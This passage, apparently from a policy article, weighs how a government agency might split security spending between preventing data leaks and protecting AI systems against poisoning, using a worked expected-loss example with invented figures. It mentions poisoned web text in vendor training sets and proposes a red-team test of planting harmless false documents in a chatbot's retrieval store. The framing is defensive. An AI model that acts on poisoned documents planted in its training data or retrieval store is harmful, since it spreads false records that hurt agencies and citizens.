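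A more practical objection is that agencies have little influence over their largest source of incoming data, vendors' training sets. They usually can't inspect these sets, so spending on integrity gives them little protection against poisoned web text. Robert Brown, a former chief technology officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, wants vendors to provide a "model bill of materials", according to GovCIO Media & Research. It would resemble the component lists that some software suppliers already provide. A buyer could learn from such a list that a model was trained on a certain web archive, but not that the archive contained 250 poisoned pages.

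The share of state CISOs who were not very confident in their partners' cybersecurity practices rose from 15% in 2022 to 31% in 2026, according to NASCIO and Deloitte. One CISO complained that vendors build AI into their products without enough transparency or state control.

The objection is weaker than it first seems, because it doesn't apply to the agency's own records, fine-tuning examples and retrieval store. An agency also can't see everything a vendor does with the data that staff upload. A contract can forbid training on that data, but the agency has to trust the vendor to comply or pay for an audit. Closed systems therefore make protections against both poisoning and leaks harder to verify.

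### What an extra million dollars would buy

Cheri Benedict, who advises the White House on cyber supply chains, has called for "ruthless prioritization" based on an organisation's key assets, FedScoop's *‘Ruthless prioritization’ needed in face of AI threats, says White House official* reports. She was answering a question about autonomous AI agents, but a CIO could apply the same principle here by estimating what each kind of loss would cost and how much a given sum would reduce its likelihood:

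yearly saving = reduction in the yearly chance of an incident × cost of one incident

The figures in this example are invented. An agency has $1 million to spend. A serious leak would cost it $20 million, and spending the money on preventing leaks would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 8%. A serious integrity failure would cost it $60 million, and spending the money on preventing those instead would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%.

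| Use of $1 million | Expected yearly loss before | Reduction in yearly chance | Cost of one incident | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing leaks | $2 million | 2 percentage points | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| Protecting integrity | $1.2 million | 1 percentage point | $60 million | $0.6 million |

Leaks are the larger risk in this example, with an expected loss of $2 million a year against $1.2 million, but the agency does better to spend the money on integrity. A CIO can therefore believe that leaks are the bigger danger and still have good reason to fund integrity first. Spending on integrity would recover its cost in 20 months and spending on leaks in 30 months, so each makes sense only if the protection lasts at least that long.

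Now suppose the agency collects taxes, and a leak of its records would cost $100 million. Cutting the chance of a leak by two percentage points then saves $2 million a year, more than three times what the spending on integrity saves. With the other figures unchanged, preventing leaks saves more than protecting integrity whenever a leak would cost more than $30 million.

The result also depends on the 2% chance of an integrity failure, the figure a real CIO would know least about. An agency can estimate how often leaks happen from its own reports and those of similar agencies, but it has no such record for poisoning. If the true chance were 0.5% and the money still halved it, the agency would save only $150,000 a year. Spending on integrity beats spending on leaks in this example only if the starting chance is above about 1.3%.

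If a second million dollars spent on integrity cut the chance of an integrity failure from 1% to 0.5%, it would save an expected $0.3 million. A first million spent on leaks would save $0.4 million, so in that case an agency with $2 million should divide the money equally between the two.

A measure that reduces both risks can save more than one aimed at either risk alone. Suppose stricter limits on what the chatbot can open, and on who can add documents to its store, cost $1 million. If they cut the chance of a leak from 10% to 8.5% and the chance of an integrity failure from 2% to 1.4%, they save $0.3 million on leaks and $0.36 million on integrity failures, or $0.66 million in total. At the tax agency they would save $1.86 million, slightly less than the $2 million saved by spending on leaks alone.

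The cost of an incident should include what citizens lose. Victims of a leak may face identity theft, and people whose benefits stop because of a false record may fall behind on rent. If the CIO counts only the agency's own bills, the estimates of both savings will be too low, and the ranking may be wrong if one kind of victim bears more of the cost than the other.

An agency can replace some of the guesswork with a test. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison advanced models. On a smaller scale, the benefits agency could ask a trusted team to submit 20 harmless false documents to a copy of its retrieval store and count how many reach the chatbot's answers. If 15 do, the store is easy to poison. The agency still wouldn't know how often a real attacker would try, so it would have to calculate the saving for several plausible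 rates and see whether the order changes.
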